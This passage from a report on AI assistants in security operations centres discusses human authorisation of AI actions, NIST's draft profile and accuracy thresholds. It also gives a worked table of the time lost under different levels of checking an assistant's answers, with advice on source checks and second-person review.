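Its policy options instead concern control, such as requiring a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI system initiates, validating the output of AI tools before and during use, and keeping a rule-based or manual alternative for critical functions. Another option would restrict autonomous generative AI in consequential functions until it has been certified. These are non-binding suggestions to policymakers.

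NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, warns that AI can give "confident yet incorrect answers". It leaves organisations to keep evaluating whether the technology is mature enough for their needs and to balance automation against human oversight. NIST was still reviewing public comments in mid-2026, according to the project's web page.

CrowdStrike published a target for speed, the 1-10-60 rule, which called for detecting an attack within one minute, investigating it within ten and fixing the problem within sixty. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on attackers, now calls the rule "kind of dead", because the average intruder spreads to other machines well before the hour is up.

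A SOC can work out its own accuracy threshold by timing some lookups, planting wrong answers to see how many its analysts catch, and estimating the harm of a missed error from past incidents. It then needs enough test questions to tell whether an assistant beats that threshold. If an assistant gets 97 of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%, which does not establish that it beats a threshold of 93%. With 291 right out of 300, the range is about 94% to 98%, which is entirely above the threshold.

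### Which answers to check

The level of checking that loses the least time also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The next table uses the same invented lookup, with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and gives the average minutes lost per question. Without a check, the analyst catches no errors. Opening the source takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of them. A check by a second person takes another 3 minutes and catches 80% of the remaining errors.

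| Harm of a missed error | No check | Source check | Source check and second person | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 120 minutes | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 480 minutes | 25.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 4,800 minutes | 241.0 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 10 |

Analysts can use an answer without checking it when an error would do little harm or soon become obvious. Examples are an explanation of an unfamiliar term, a suggestion of where to look next, or wording for a note that the analyst will edit. A log search written by the assistant is riskier than it looks, because a faulty search may return nothing and the analyst may conclude that there is no threat.

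Analysts should open the source for anything they will record or act on, such as a technique identifier, a file hash or a statement about what a group does. They should compare MITRE's definition of a technique with the evidence, and compare the whole of any list with the ATT&CK page.

A second person should review decisions that could let an attacker stay or could disrupt the organisation. These include closing a serious alert as harmless, disconnecting a server that many people use, blocking a large range of addresses, and sending indicators to other organisations. A second person should also review any report to management that names the group responsible for an attack.

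In the last row of the table, manual work seems better for the most serious decisions only because the figures exclude human error. If one manual answer in 200 were wrong, manual work would average 34 minutes, compared with about 17 for the assistant with two reviewers.

The second person adds much less if both people read the same persuasive explanation and make the same mistake, so the second person should look at the evidence and reach a verdict before seeing the assistant's answer. When an intruder is active, one analyst can first take a step that is easy to reverse, such as locking an ordinary account, and call the second person before doing anything harder to reverse.
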